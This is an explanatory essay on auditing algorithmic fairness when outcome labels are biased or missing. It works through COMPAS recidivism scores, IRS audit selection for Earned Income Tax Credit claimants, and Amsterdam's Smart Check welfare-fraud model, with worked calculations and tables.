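In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) call people who reoffend without being arrested "hidden recidivists" and use α for their share of a group. Because α is unknown, they use a sensitivity analysis on it to work out what an auditor can still conclude.

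To keep the mathematics simple, the researchers assumed that police never arrest an innocent person and that every Black defendant who reoffended was arrested, so that hidden offending occurs only among white defendants. They acknowledge that neither assumption is realistic. But α can also be read as the *additional* hidden offending among white defendants, which one would expect if police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely.

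The effect depends on how many hidden recidivists the tool had flagged. Each one whom it had flagged turns an apparent false positive into a correct flag. Each one whom it had not flagged turns an apparent success into a missed offender. If α₁ is the share of the group who are hidden and flagged, and α₀ the share who are hidden and not flagged, then:

- true FPR = (share wrongly flagged in the records − α₁) / (share with no new arrest − α)
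- true FNR = (share missed in the records + α₀) / (share with a new arrest + α)

Fogliato and colleagues focused mainly on α = 0.12, the value at which white and Black defendants reoffend equally often. Applied to ProPublica's counts, this value implies that about 294 of the 2,454 white defendants reoffended without an arrest. The table shows the formulas' results at this value.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
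|---|---|---|---|
| White, as recorded | 23.5% | 47.7% | 59.1% |
| White, tool flagged none of the hidden recidivists | 29.2% | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| White, tool flagged them as often as arrested ones | 16.3% | 47.7% | 77.2% |
| White, tool flagged all of them | 4.6% | 36.6% | 93.6% |
| Black, as recorded | 44.8% | 28.0% | 63.0% |

Even with equal base rates, Black defendants have the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate in every row of the table. This contradicts how many people had read Chouldechova's formula, which was that the gap in error rates was a harmless by-product of different base rates and would vanish if the groups reoffended equally often. In the middle case, which seems the most natural starting point, the gap in false positive rates grows from 21 to 28 points. Precision is no longer similar either. A flag is now right 77% of the time for white defendants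 and 63% of the time for Black defendants.

Hidden offending among white defendants could narrow one of the two gaps, but Fogliato and colleagues proved that it cannot narrow both at once. To close the gap in false positive rates, about 29% of all white defendants would have to be hidden recidivists whom COMPAS had not flagged. White defendants would then reoffend much more often than Black defendants, and COMPAS would fail to flag 70% of the white defendants who reoffended. The gap in false negative rates cannot close, because even if every apparent false positive among white defendants were a hidden recidivist, their false negative rate would fall only to 35%.

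The evidence for calibration is much weaker. At α = 0.04, some patterns of unrecorded reoffending would make COMPAS fail the usual statistical test, and at 0.07 all of them might. Under another common test, 20 unrecorded reoffenders among more than 2,000 white defendants would be enough for it to fail, if all 20 had a score of 8. If no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could go unrecorded, which rules out such extreme concentration, it would still take only 30.

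So if hidden offending is more common among white defendants, ProPublica's finding holds up better than the reply to it. That conclusion is less secure if Black defendants also have hidden offences, which they surely do. Suppose 12% of each group are hidden recidivists, and COMPAS flagged all of the Black ones and none of the white ones. The false positive rate would then be 26.7% for Black defendants and 29.2% for white defendants, slightly reversing the gap. This combination is far-fetched and would widen the gap in false negative rates, but the arrest records cannot rule it out.

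Label bias can also create an apparent disparity where none exists. The researchers built a second score from the records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006. It overestimated white offenders' risk of a new arrest, so an auditor might recommend lowering their scores. But a value of α as low as 0.03 could account for the whole discrepancy. In that case the scores would already be calibrated for offending, and lowering them would unjustifiably favour white offenders.

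### Whether wide bounds are useful

An obvious objection is that such an analysis can produce a range too wide to help a court much in deciding whether to keep a tool. One common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who does not. In the COMPAS data, it was about 0.69 for both groups. At α = 0.12, the true value for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than a coin toss, to 0.84.

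But an auditor who reports 0.69 alone is assuming that α is zero, which is among the least plausible values. Some of the bounds are narrow enough to settle a question. They showed that equal base rates would not remove the gap in error rates, and how little it takes to undermine the calibration result. Where the bounds are too wide, the organisation at least knows that its records cannot justify a decision.

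Adding assumptions narrows the bounds but makes them depend on whether those assumptions hold. The worst cases put every hidden recidivist on one side of the threshold, whereas simulations by Fogliato and colleagues suggest that hidden recidivists are usually spread across the scores. An auditor could also assume that all reoffenders of the same race are equally likely to escape arrest, then estimate that likelihood from the data. When the researchers tried two standard estimators of this kind, one put the share of white reoffenders who escaped arrest at 12% to 18%, depending on the model, and the other at about 55%. These estimates are too far apart to use for corrections. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which repeated the COMPAS analysis with software for varying such assumptions, likewise warns that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security.

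Much of the newer work on recidivism scores addresses other kinds of uncertainty. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) trains models on data from the US National Institute of Justice and tests whether racial disparities could be due to chance. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) checks whether the disparity in COMPAS exceeds a tolerance the auditor fixes in advance, and distinguishes formal proof of a violation from a more sensitive screen for possible ones. Both improve on comparing two percentages by eye. But a significance test can only rule out chance, and a disparity that comes from policing would easily be statistically significant.

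Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, report bounds rather than single figures for the counterfactual fairness of COMPAS. Counterfactual fairness concerns whether a person's score would have been different had that person been of another race, other things being equal. This causal question cannot be fully answered from the data, even if every arrest record is right.

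### Arrests for violent crime as a cleaner label

Many researchers now test risk scores against arrests for violence alone, because police have less discretion over violent crimes than over drug possession. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the case for doing so. In surveys of crime victims, the racial make-up of violent offenders roughly matches that of the people arrested. Several studies of crimes known to the police have also found that Black offenders were less likely than white offenders to be arrested, the opposite of the pattern for drugs.

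The researchers then examined about 3.5 million violent incidents from 16 US states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Police had recorded the offender's race whether or not they made an arrest, usually because the victim had described the person. The table shows the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
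| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Most of the difference in arrest rates between Black and white offenders comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less.

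A score trained on these arrests would underestimate risk in Memphis compared with Nashville. It would also underestimate the risk that sex offenders pose, because few rapes lead to an arrest. Murder and rape have the smallest racial gaps, but murder is rare and most rapes go unsolved, so neither makes a good label on its own.

Even the direction of the racial bias is uncertain. In the researchers' statistical models, the link between race and arrest varied with the victim's race, the offender's age and the police force, and it reversed for some subsets of crimes. An earlier study they cite found that violent incidents were less likely to lead to an arrest when the offender was Black. But in incidents where Black and white people had offended together, the same study found that the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a meta-analysis that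 also found police were more likely to arrest Black suspects. None of these studies covers crimes that police never hear about, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes.

Violent arrests are probably still a better label than all arrests, since they at least exclude the offences with the strongest evidence of biased policing. But they provide a smaller sample, as only 652 of the 4,020 people in ProPublica's analysis of violent crime had a new violent arrest. Changing the label also didn't remove the disparity. Black defendants were still about twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged for violence.

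### Repairs that keep arrest as the label

A developer who has to predict arrests can leave out inputs that reflect policing more than behaviour. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, whose condition for dropping inputs also applied to the health-cost models, give a defendant's neighbourhood as an example. If police patrol some areas more heavily, a defendant's address helps to predict an arrest but may do little to predict offending.

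Another option is to train the model to have more equal error rates on the recorded outcomes. Fogliato and colleagues tested two such methods on the COMPAS data. With both, equal true error rates became possible once α exceeded 0.08, whereas with an ordinary model that flagged the same share of people, they were impossible at any α up to 0.2. This is encouraging, but the test assumed that only white defendants had hidden offences. Fogliato and colleagues warned in 2021 that if arrests are biased in some other way, a correction based on them could make the true disparity worse.

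Critics of such corrections say that they put the public at risk by making predictions less accurate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai measured the loss on the COMPAS data. When they required a model to label Black defendants high risk as often as other defendants, its accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for everyone else. They argue that these figures overstate the loss, because accuracy was measured against biased arrest records, and that the corrected model might predict violent crime better. Their first point is sound, but the second is only a possibility, because testing it would require a record of actual offences, which the critics also lack.

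## US tax audit selection, checked with random audits

Every year the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) picks some tax returns at random and audits them almost line by line, which gives it a kind of evidence that courts lack. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used these random audits to test how the agency ordinarily chooses whom to audit. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at roughly three to five times the rate of everyone else, although the agency does not know anyone's race.

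The team, which included economists from the IRS and the Treasury, had data on about 148 million returns for 2014 and on the 780,627 ordinary audits that followed. The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, so the researchers estimated it from other data. The IRS also learns what a person really owed only by auditing the return, so it lacks this information for more than 99% of filers, a problem known as selective labels. The researchers therefore used the random audits for data on what people owed.

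### Estimating race from names and addresses

The researchers calculated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from three clues: first name, surname and neighbourhood. The method starts with the odds that anyone in the population is Black, then multiplies them by a ratio for each clue:

odds given all three clues = odds in the population × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

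Each ratio compares how common the clue is among Black people with how common it is among others. About 12.2% of the US population was Black in 2014, which gives starting odds of 0.139. If a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the surname three times as common and the neighbourhood four times as common, the odds become 0.139 × 2 × 3 × 4, or 3.3, and the probability is 77%.

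The multiplication assumes that the clues are unrelated among people of the same race. This is doubtful, since relatives share surnames and often live near each other. But when the researchers estimated race from neighbourhood alone, which avoids the assumption, their results hardly changed.

### How two estimates bracket the gap

A probability of 77% does not establish a taxpayer's race, and both of the obvious ways to estimate a racial gap from such probabilities introduce errors. Suppose an auditor uses names and addresses to divide 2,000 taxpayers into two sets, and knows that the first is 80% Black and the second 20%, but not which taxpayers are Black.

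| | Black taxpayers | Other taxpayers | Examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 800, of whom the agency examines 4% | 200, of whom it examines 2% | 36 |
| Second set | 200, of whom it examines 2% | 800, of whom it examines 1% | 12 |

The true examination rates are 3.6% for Black taxpayers and 1.2% for others, a gap of 2.4 percentage points.

The *probabilistic* estimator counts everyone in the first set as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black taxpayer. It gives rates of 3.12% and 1.68%, a gap of 1.44 percentage points. This gap is too small because the estimator assigns Black taxpayers 80% of the first set's 36 examinations, or 28.8, when they received 32.

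The *linear* estimator fits a straight line to audit rates at different estimated probabilities that a taxpayer is Black, then extends the line to 0% and 100%. The audit rate rises by 2.4 percentage points between probabilities of 20% and 80%, so the estimated gap over the full range is 4 points. This estimate is too large because race explains only part of the rise. Within each race, the agency audits people with a higher estimated probability of being Black more often, perhaps because they are poorer.

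Elzayn and colleagues derived the size of each error in large samples. Let D be the true gap, Y whether the agency examined a taxpayer, B whether the taxpayer is Black, and b the estimated probability of being Black. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, Var is the variance and E is the average. Then:

- probabilistic estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)
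- linear estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, the agency examines Black people more often than others. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, it examines those with a higher estimated probability more often. When both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. When they have opposite signs, both estimates err in the same direction, so the true gap lies outside the range between them. The formulas also require calibrated probabilities, meaning that 77% of people with an estimated probability of 77% are Black.

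Checking these conditions requires data on people whose race is known. North Carolina's public voter records include race, and Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million of them to tax returns. Both covariances were positive for taxpayers overall and for those who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. Among people who did not claim it, the sign of the second covariance was uncertain, so the upper estimate for that group may not be a true upper limit. Voter records from six other states gave similar results.

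| | Gap, probabilistic | Gap, linear | Rate for Black taxpayers relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All taxpayers | 0.81 points | 1.34 points | 2.9 to 4.7 times |
| EITC claimants | 1.96 points | 2.90 points | 2.9 to 4.4 times |
| Everyone else | 0.10 points | 0.18 points | |

The range is wide, but both ends support the same conclusion. An earlier method that makes no such assumptions about the covariances could not show which group the IRS audited more often. The researchers found similar gaps in four other years between 2010 and 2018.

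### What the random examinations added

The IRS audited 1.4% of EITC claimants and 0.3% of other taxpayers. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, but in the study's main breakdown this explained only about a fifth of the overall gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers. About 70% came from the difference in audit rates between Black and other claimants. The Dependent Database, a largely automated programme that did not use race as an input, selected roughly three quarters of the audited claimants.

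One possible explanation was that Black claimants underpaid more tax. The researchers could not test this with ordinary audits, which covered only people the IRS already suspected. They instead used random audits from the National Research Program, which covers between 13,500 and 15,500 returns a year. They pooled 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 and weighted the results to represent all filers, because the IRS samples some types of return more heavily than others.

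Black claimants tended to have underpaid somewhat more. But Elzayn and colleagues combined the random and ordinary examinations to compare claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts, and estimated that Black claimants were examined at a higher rate at every level of underpayment.

The researchers then treated the claimants in the random sample as the whole population and tested four selection rules on them. Each rule ranked the returns and selected the top 1.45%, the share the IRS actually examined. Two rules ranked returns by what the random examinations had found, which no agency could know in advance. The other two used predictions from models trained on largely the same information the IRS has. The table shows probabilistic estimates of the examination rates.

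| Returns ranked by | Rate, Black claimants | Rate, other claimants | Average underpayment per selected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

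The choice of prediction target determines which group the agency audits more often. Government documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who claim credits without qualifying, and the model that predicted overclaimed credits nearly reproduced the real gap in audit rates. This is strong evidence that the target caused much of the disparity, although the details of the IRS's models are still confidential.

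The two targets select returns with different kinds of error. Of the returns with the largest overclaimed credits, 80% claimed a child or other dependant who did not qualify, and 27% understated business income. Of those with the largest total underpayments, 27% claimed a dependant who did not qualify, and 86% understated business income. Black claimants more often made mistakes about dependants, possibly because fewer of them are married and a person generally cannot claim an unmarried partner's child. The people who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black. Some had high incomes but reported so little that they appeared to qualify for the credit. A rule based only on overclaimed credits gives these people low priority, because no one can overclaim more than the maximum EITC, which was $6,143 in 2014.

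Prediction errors widened the gap further. Selecting by true overclaimed credits produces a gap of 1.08 points, while selecting by predicted ones produces a gap of 1.75, close to the actual gap of 1.96. One likely cause is that the birth records the IRS uses to check family relationships lack the father's details much more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

Selecting audits by predicted total underpayment would not equalise the rates either. The IRS would audit other claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants, a larger imbalance than selecting by true underpayment would produce. The study recommends moving at least partly towards predicting total underpayment.

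### What the change would cost

If the IRS examined the same number of returns but ranked them by predicted total underpayment instead of predicted overclaimed credits, it would find about 70% more underpaid tax. Examining an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS an average of $369.70 in staff time, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. Such business returns would rise from 3% to 93% of those examined, which implies that the average cost would rise from about $33 to $345. On these figures, the IRS would spend an extra $312 in staff time per examination and find an extra $4,200 in tax, before appeals and unpaid debts.

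With a fixed budget, however, the credit rule finds more underpaid tax. Ten examinations under the credit rule cost about as much as one under the total-tax rule, and together they find about $60,000, compared with $10,000. An agency that made fewer examinations could pick only the most promising returns, but the average underpayment would have to rise sixfold to match the credit rule. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that the switch would probably require fewer examinations at first. They suggest that the IRS could eventually check more business deductions by mail, which is cheaper.

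A compromise would keep the current share of audits that go to business returns and rank returns by total underpayment within that limit. In the researchers' simulation, this selected more Black claimants than ranking without the limit, but the racial gap was still smaller than it is now.

### The agency's response

IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel first acknowledged the problem in May 2023, writing that Black taxpayers "may be audited at higher rates than would be expected", as CBS News reported. That September, the IRS (2023) told the Senate Finance Committee in a letter that internal work had confirmed the study's general findings. The agency promised fewer mail audits focused on tax credits and had already changed how its risk score used information about where children live.

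In *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) counted 86,521 new EITC examinations in the main division responsible, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. A cut like this narrows the overall racial gap because fewer claimants are examined. But it doesn't change how the agency selects claimants, so Black claimants could still face three times the risk of examination that others face.

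To change how it selects returns, the IRS introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing parental records. Data remained incomplete for fathers, particularly Black and Hispanic fathers. The agency also planned two pilots. One would test a machine-learning model against the Dependent Database, and the other, which began in August 2024, selects EITC returns for mail checks of business expenses.

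In May 2025 TIGTA reported that the IRS had no results yet and no measurable goals for reducing the disparity. IRS officials said that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of examination, but TIGTA found it unclear how they would measure noncompliance by race. The random examinations offer a way to do this, and Elzayn and colleagues had already used them for this comparison. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its selection every year.

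The agency also blamed dishonest tax preparers. It estimated that Black taxpayers made up 26% of EITC claimants who used high-risk preparers and 20% of all EITC claimants, according to the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024). The subcommittee could not verify that preparers had contributed to the gap in audit rates. The difference between 20% and 26% could hardly explain a threefold gap, and Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that the use of preparers was a substantial cause.

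The Trump administration closed the Treasury's Equity Hub in early 2025, which probably stalled work on the racial disparity in audits (Bloomberg Tax, *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate*, 2025). The IRS also lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff within a year and started about 30% fewer examinations of individuals in fiscal 2025 (The Fiscal Times, *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts*, 2026). Its division for small businesses and the self-employed stopped opening new examinations from March to September 2025. These losses make it harder to pursue unreported business income. In September 2026, IRS examinations still fell mainly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers (Hood, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, 2026). It is unclear whether the racial gap among EITC claimants has narrowed.

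### When biased selection favours the group it targeted

Without random examinations, an agency would have to train its model on the people it had chosen to examine. Rambachan and Roth (2020) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that such a model can favor a group that past choices were biased against, rather than inherit the bias as many people assume. They call this bias reversal.

The main example is police searches for contraband. Officers search anyone whose estimated chance of carrying it is at least c, but they lower this threshold by τ for one group. They also notice behaviour that nobody records. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, of whom 50 behave suspiciously. In both groups, 40% of the suspicious people carry contraband, compared with 10% of the others. If c is 30% and τ is 25 percentage points for group B, officers search only the 50 suspicious people in group A but all 100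 people in group B. What a model learns depends on its label and on which people are in its training data.

| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, trained only on people searched | 40% | 25% |
| Contraband, with everyone not searched counted as carrying none | 20% | 25% |
| The officers' decision to search | 50% | 100% |
| True share carrying contraband | 25% | 25% |

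The first model favours group B, the group the officers discriminated against. The officers searched only people in group A whose behaviour had already aroused suspicion, so the model overestimates that group's risk. They searched everyone in group B, which gave an accurate rate. The other two models reproduce the officers' bias. Developers can therefore turn one kind of bias into the other by filling in missing outcomes with zeros, which may seem like harmless data cleaning.

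Bias reversal requires selective labels and a decision-maker who both applies a lower threshold to one group and uses information missing from the data. The proof also assumes that the recorded outcome is correct, which would be false if officers planted evidence on some people or ignored it on others.

These conditions fit the IRS poorly. An automated programme selects most of the EITC returns that are audited, which leaves little room for an examiner's unrecorded impressions. The recorded audit outcomes may also be wrong. The IRS generally disallows a claim when the taxpayer does not answer a mail examination, so an eligible person who does not reply is recorded as having overclaimed. Elzayn and colleagues note that failure to respond is more common among Black taxpayers and does not necessarily mean that they were ineligible. A model trained on these results could learn to overestimate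 Black claimants' errors, even if bias reversal had some effect in the opposite direction.

Random selection does not correct label bias of this kind, because it determines whom the agency examines, and examiners can still reach the wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge that even the random examinations miss some underpaid tax, and that their results could be distorted if the amount missed differs by race. An auditor of the algorithm who suspects such a difference can bound the error, as with unrecorded offences in the COMPAS data.

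### The price of random checks

The National Research Program examines roughly 15,000 filers a year, or about one return in 10,000. Even people who filed correctly must document almost every line of their return. Examinations can be especially hard on poor households. Elzayn and colleagues cite evidence that they can discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to, and note that the IRS typically freezes the refunds of the lowest-income taxpayers while it examines them. The filers examined bear these burdens, while the whole population can benefit from better selection.

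A tax audit can establish what somebody already owed, but a lender has to lend the money to find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid it. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, warn that random approvals may be unethical in lending, hiring and disease screening. People approved at random may end up with bad credit, an insecure job or unnecessary medical tests. A court also could not reasonably release or jail defendants at random.

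But avoiding random decisions can also do harm, and ordinary performance figures can hide it. Chien and colleagues simulated a lending system whose initial training data included no successful borrowers from a group that made up 15% of applicants. The model rejected everyone in that group in every round, so retraining never corrected the error. Its AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy used for COMPAS, was 0.81 on the data the system had collected but 0.66 on an unbiased sample. A system that started with representative data scored 0.80 on its own collected data and 0.76 on the unbiased sample, so the worse system would have looked slightly better in the lender's own figures.

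As an alternative, Chien and colleagues tested recourse, which means telling rejected applicants what they could change to be approved. Those who make the change get a loan, and the lender can see whether they repay, which supplies the missing outcomes. This worked best when the change also made applicants more likely to repay. If it only raised their scores, the lender would be approving people who were no more likely to repay than before. When developers don't know which kind of change they are asking for, the researchers recommend combining recourse with some random approvals.

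## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, corrected and then piloted

The tax researchers had data from random examinations, but Amsterdam trained Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications, on past investigations of people the city had chosen to investigate. Before using the model, the city tested it for bias and corrected the bias it found. When the city then piloted the corrected model on live applications, the model was biased in the opposite direction.

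Amsterdam disclosed its code and several versions of the model to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Outsiders rarely get this much access to a government system. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that comparatively few independent evaluations exist of the systems that welfare and employment services use. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the tests, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the project's history.

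Amsterdam had reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had fallen in 2021 over a childcare benefits scandal in which an algorithm helped single out nearly 35,000 parents who were wrongly accused of fraud. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city wanted more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who is overpaid has to pay the money back.

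### How the model selected applications

Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer applicants and find problems with a larger share of them.

Smart Check used 15 features. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, they drew on an applicant's address and housing, previous benefits, assets and income. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff could see what had raised a score. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56. One enforcement officer then checked whether the application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and an employee in a different department made the decision.

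A flag therefore did not mean a rejection, but it could still harm the applicant. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, and the investigation may delay payments. By the city's own figures, more than half of its investigations of applications find no wrongdoing.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. The label was "investigation-worthy" rather than fraud, and the city admitted that caseworkers could interpret that term differently. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned that the model could pick up caseworkers' past biases against an ethnic group.

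Enforcement records elsewhere in the Netherlands give this worry some support. In October 2026, Dutch media reported that an internal analysis at UWV, the national benefits agency, had found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly (Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*).

The training data also contained a far higher share of suspicious cases than the model would be used on. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas the ordinary process flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

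Smart Check showed bias even though it did not use gender, nationality or age, and its designers tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) identifies the use of such sensitive information as a frequent cause of bias.

### Four verdicts on one model

Lighthouse Reports published these rates for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch rate relative to Dutch |
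|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | 1.53 |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | 0.84 |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | 1.70 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% | 1.29 |

Non-Dutch applicants appear worse treated on three of the measures, by margins from 29% to 70%. On the false discovery rate, Dutch applicants appear worse treated, because flags on them were more often mistaken.

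The published rates also reveal how often each group's applications carried the investigation-worthy label. The share of a group that is wrongly flagged equals the false positive rate times the share of the group that does not deserve investigation. If p is the base rate, then:

- Dutch: 1 − p = 13.70 / 25.86, so p is about 47%
- non-Dutch: 1 − p = 17.68 / 43.88, so p is about 60%

The table uses these base rates to convert the percentages into numbers of people, showing what the model would do with 1,000 applicants from each group.

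| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved investigation, flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Deserved investigation, missed | 261 | 243 |
| Did not deserve it, flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Did not deserve it, left alone | 393 | 226 |

The model missed 56% of the Dutch applications that deserved investigation and 41% of the non-Dutch ones. Its flags were right more often for non-Dutch applicants, mainly because more non-Dutch applications carried the label. If caseworkers had applied the label too readily to non-Dutch people, the true difference would be smaller than the measured one.

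The city chose to equalise the last measure in the first table, the wrongly flagged share of each group. It reasoned that an unfounded investigation harms people and that all groups should bear this burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions. The chosen measure is also easier to calculate, because the city only needs to verify the applications the model flagged. A false positive rate would also require knowing which unflagged applications deserved investigation.

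But even when the same share of each group is wrongly flagged, applicants who do not deserve investigation can face a higher risk of being flagged in one group than in the other. Suppose the city had reduced the wrongly flagged share of non-Dutch applicants to 13.70%, matching the Dutch figure, with the base rates unchanged. The model would then have met the city's standard of fairness. Yet only about 403 in every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants did not deserve investigation, so 137 mistaken flags would give them a false positive rate of 34%, against 26% for Dutch applicants.

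### Reweighting the training data

Before the pilot, the city tested the original model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

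Unusually, the city also measured its caseworkers' errors. The caseworkers erred in the other direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. The city needed this comparison to know whether the model would make its existing process more or less fair.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Training reduces the model's total error over all examples, so an example with double weight counts twice. The city gave more weight to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less to the other two groups.

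A common way to set such weights is to divide the number of examples there would be if group and label were unrelated by the number there are. Suppose the training data held 1,000 people from each group, and 470 of the Western and 600 of the non-Western cases were labelled investigation-worthy. The overall rate would be 53.5%, which gives these weights:

| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | 535 / 470 = 1.14 | 535 / 600 = 0.89 |
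| Not investigation-worthy | 465 / 530 = 0.88 | 465 / 400 = 1.16 |

After weighting, both groups have a rate of 53.5%, so features that merely distinguish the groups are less useful to the model. Weighting does not change the labels. If caseworkers wrongly labelled 50 non-Western applicants as worth investigating, those 50 keep that label and have slightly less influence on the model, as do the non-Western applicants who were correctly given it.

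On the pre-pilot applications, the method gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags, as the city wanted. The city did not try to correct other differences, and the one between men and women remained. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to its public Algorithm Register entry, the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

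The model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children. Reweighting widened this gap, and the city did not notice. Reweighting changes how much each feature adds to everyone's score, so a change meant for one group can easily affect another that shares some of its features. A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

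Results from other data are similarly uneven. *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* (2023) tested reweighting on income data and on the COMPAS records. Reweighting reduced bias by varying amounts, depending on the model type and the protected characteristic, and some bias remained on some measures.

### Does fixing one measure always worsen another?

Reweighting narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports says that such a result is mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ, and that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

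This claim goes further than the theorem behind it. The formula in the COMPAS case implies that an imperfect model cannot close every gap at once when base rates differ, but the model may still be able to narrow them all.

The two groups in Amsterdam had base rates of 47% and 60%. A hypothetical, more accurate model might miss 20% of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flag 10% of the others, in both groups.

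| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | Original model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 points | 8.9 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 4.6 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 0 |
| False negative rate | 14.8 points | 0 |
| Wrongly flagged, share of whole group | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |

Every gap shrinks with this model, but Amsterdam didn't have it and might not have been able to build it from the data it held. Reweighting adds no information about applicants. If it mainly makes a model stricter about which non-Dutch applicants it flags, those it still flags will tend to be the clearest cases, and their false discovery rate will fall even further below the Dutch one. The reporters observed this trade-off. Even then, the gap in the share of people flagged would probably narrow along with the gap in false positive rates.

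Better features or more reliable labels can narrow several gaps at once, so an organisation should check whether they are available before it accepts a trade-off between groups.

Correcting the model for one group hurt parents, although no theorem makes such harm unavoidable. The city could have discovered the harm by testing for it.

### What happened in the live pilot

From June to August 2023, by Lighthouse Reports' dates, the city ran the reweighted model on all incoming applications, nearly 1,600 of them. Flags now had consequences. (The city's own sources date the start to April.)

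In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants. Both differences were in the opposite direction in the original model's pre-pilot test. The model was also supposed to reduce the number of people investigated, but it increased it, and the applications it flagged were barely more likely to deserve investigation than those flagged by caseworkers.

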